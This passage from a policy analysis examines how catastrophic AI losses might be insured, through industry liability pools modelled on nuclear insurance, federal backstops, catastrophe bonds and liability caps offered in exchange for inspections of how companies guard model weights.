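The companies could afford their shares. Anthropic's would be about 2 percent of the roughly $131 billion it had on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia each earned more than $60 billion in 2024 and could pay theirs with about two weeks' profit. But a company that is rich today could be short of money when a claim arrives, and Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing.

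How much of the damage $16 billion would cover depends on the disaster. US officials put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion. The AIUC report describes a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. This is a scenario rather than a forecast. An engineered pandemic could cost far more.

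| Total loss | Part that $16 billion would cover | Each company's share if the six paid for everything |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | All | $1.7 billion |
| $100 billion | 16 percent | $16.7 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1.6 percent | $167 billion |

A $16 billion pool would therefore cover a bad cyberattack but not the disasters people most fear. The companies could afford a larger pool, though at $1 trillion Anthropic's share would exceed the money it had on hand.

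A pool of six would also be fragile. If one company went bankrupt, the pool would lose a sixth of its money, whereas the reactor pool loses about 1 percent when a reactor leaves. Equal shares would be hard to justify because Nvidia mainly sells chips and the other companies' models may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Each member of the pool would pay about 17 percent of any loss within the pool's limit, so it would have a strong interest in its rivals' safety. Reactor owners could act on that interest by inspecting one another, since most of them do not compete for the same customers. AI companies do compete, and an inspector from Google would learn valuable secrets at OpenAI, so a neutral inspector would have to inspect them.

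### Causation, prices and correlated losses

After a reactor accident, everyone knows which reactor failed, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether the attackers used AI or whose AI they used. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. If the attackers used the developer's service, its logs may show that they did, but a stolen copy of the model running on the thief's computers leaves no such record with the developer.

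Even if victims identify the model, they may not be able to prove that it made the difference. Suppose that an attack would have had a 2 percent chance of success without the model and had a 3 percent chance with it. After a successful attack, the probability that the model made the difference is:

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 33 percent

As with cancers after a reactor accident, most courts would reject every claim because the probability of causation is below 50 percent. Legislators are already drafting their own tests of causation. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident in itself. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

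Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Nuclear insurers offered cover in 1957 with hardly any record either, but they could send engineers to examine reactors that would change little for decades. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months and restrict access to the most dangerous ones. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models.

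Correlated losses are a more basic problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50 million each, and every customer has a 1 percent chance of a total loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $500 million, and will almost never face more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and would all suffer a total loss from the same defect, there is a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of $50 billion in claims. The average loss is the same, but the insurer now needs $50 billion to be safe, rather than the $1 billion that would cover 20 independent claims. Spreading the policies among several insurers would not remove the danger, because their customers may also depend on the same model.

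A pool has nobody to charge for the continuing use of open-weight models. A reactor's owner operates it and earns money from it, but the developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from the copies other people run. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule would make the developer pay anyway. That could work for Meta, but it would bankrupt a small developer, and an American court would struggle to collect from a Chinese developer. The pool's members would then have to pay for disasters caused by outsiders' models or leave the victims without compensation.

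### The state as insurer of last resort

Only a government could pay for most of a trillion-dollar loss. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare federal coverage that would begin only after developers' own insurance and an industry pool had paid. It argues that this guarantee would cost nothing if AI proves insurable. That is too optimistic, because companies may take more risks if they know the state will cover the worst losses. The research received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, and the report also recommends such verification.

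In a separate 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the state charge for its guarantee. Developers would have to buy it, at a fee that rose with the danger of their models. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that danger in a survey designed to reward honest answers. A company could lower its fee by reducing the risk, an incentive that a free guarantee does not provide. The proposal's weakness is that nobody could check the estimates against results, because the catastrophes in question should almost never happen.

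Investors could take over part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. Buyers receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is set aside in advance, so victims need not wait for Congress to approve compensation. But the bond must define the disaster precisely, and investors may ask for a very high return if they can't estimate how likely it is.

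Any federal guarantee would need to define precisely which events it covers. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

### A cap in return for inspection

Unlike the nuclear companies of 1957, AI companies have built their products without a cap on liability, so the government does not need to offer one to attract them. It could still offer a cap in exchange for something it lacks, such as the right to inspect how companies guard their weights.

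Several proposals would give developers legal protection for less than that. The Illinois bill mainly requires published reports. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that volunteer, which would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. A bill in Ohio would license private verifiers and let courts presume that a verified company was not liable, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of misconduct such as hiding a serious risk. It would also bar the verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This helps with conflicts of interest, but the verifier still loses no money when it approves a dangerous model, an objection AI Frontiers raises to such schemes generally.

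A cap is also worth very different amounts to different companies. For a given disaster, it saves a company:

the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller − the cap

If liability were capped at $16 billion, a company with $131 billion in assets would save $84 billion in a disaster that caused $100 billion in damage. A start-up with $1 billion would save nothing, because bankruptcy already limits its loss to that $1 billion. Rich companies might therefore accept inspectors in exchange for a cap, but small ones would have no reason to. The government would have to require small companies to accept inspection and carry insurance as conditions of a license.

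The best argument for a cap is that victims could never have collected more than the company's assets, so they may do better with a smaller but certain sum. One objection is that the richest developers would lose part of their financial reason to prevent the worst disasters. Inspection can replace some of that incentive, though INPO and the NRC both missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor. It would therefore be reasonable to offer a cap only to companies that give inspectors the right to examine their security, and to withdraw it from any company that deceives them. In that case, the pool could still pay victims first and recover the money from the company later.

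The law would also have to specify whether the liability cap and the insurance apply to stolen copies. Nuclear liability insurance covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage at a reactor or during transport of its fuel, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI policy would need to cover harm that occurs after the developer has retired the model and stopped paying premiums, because a thief could still use the weights.
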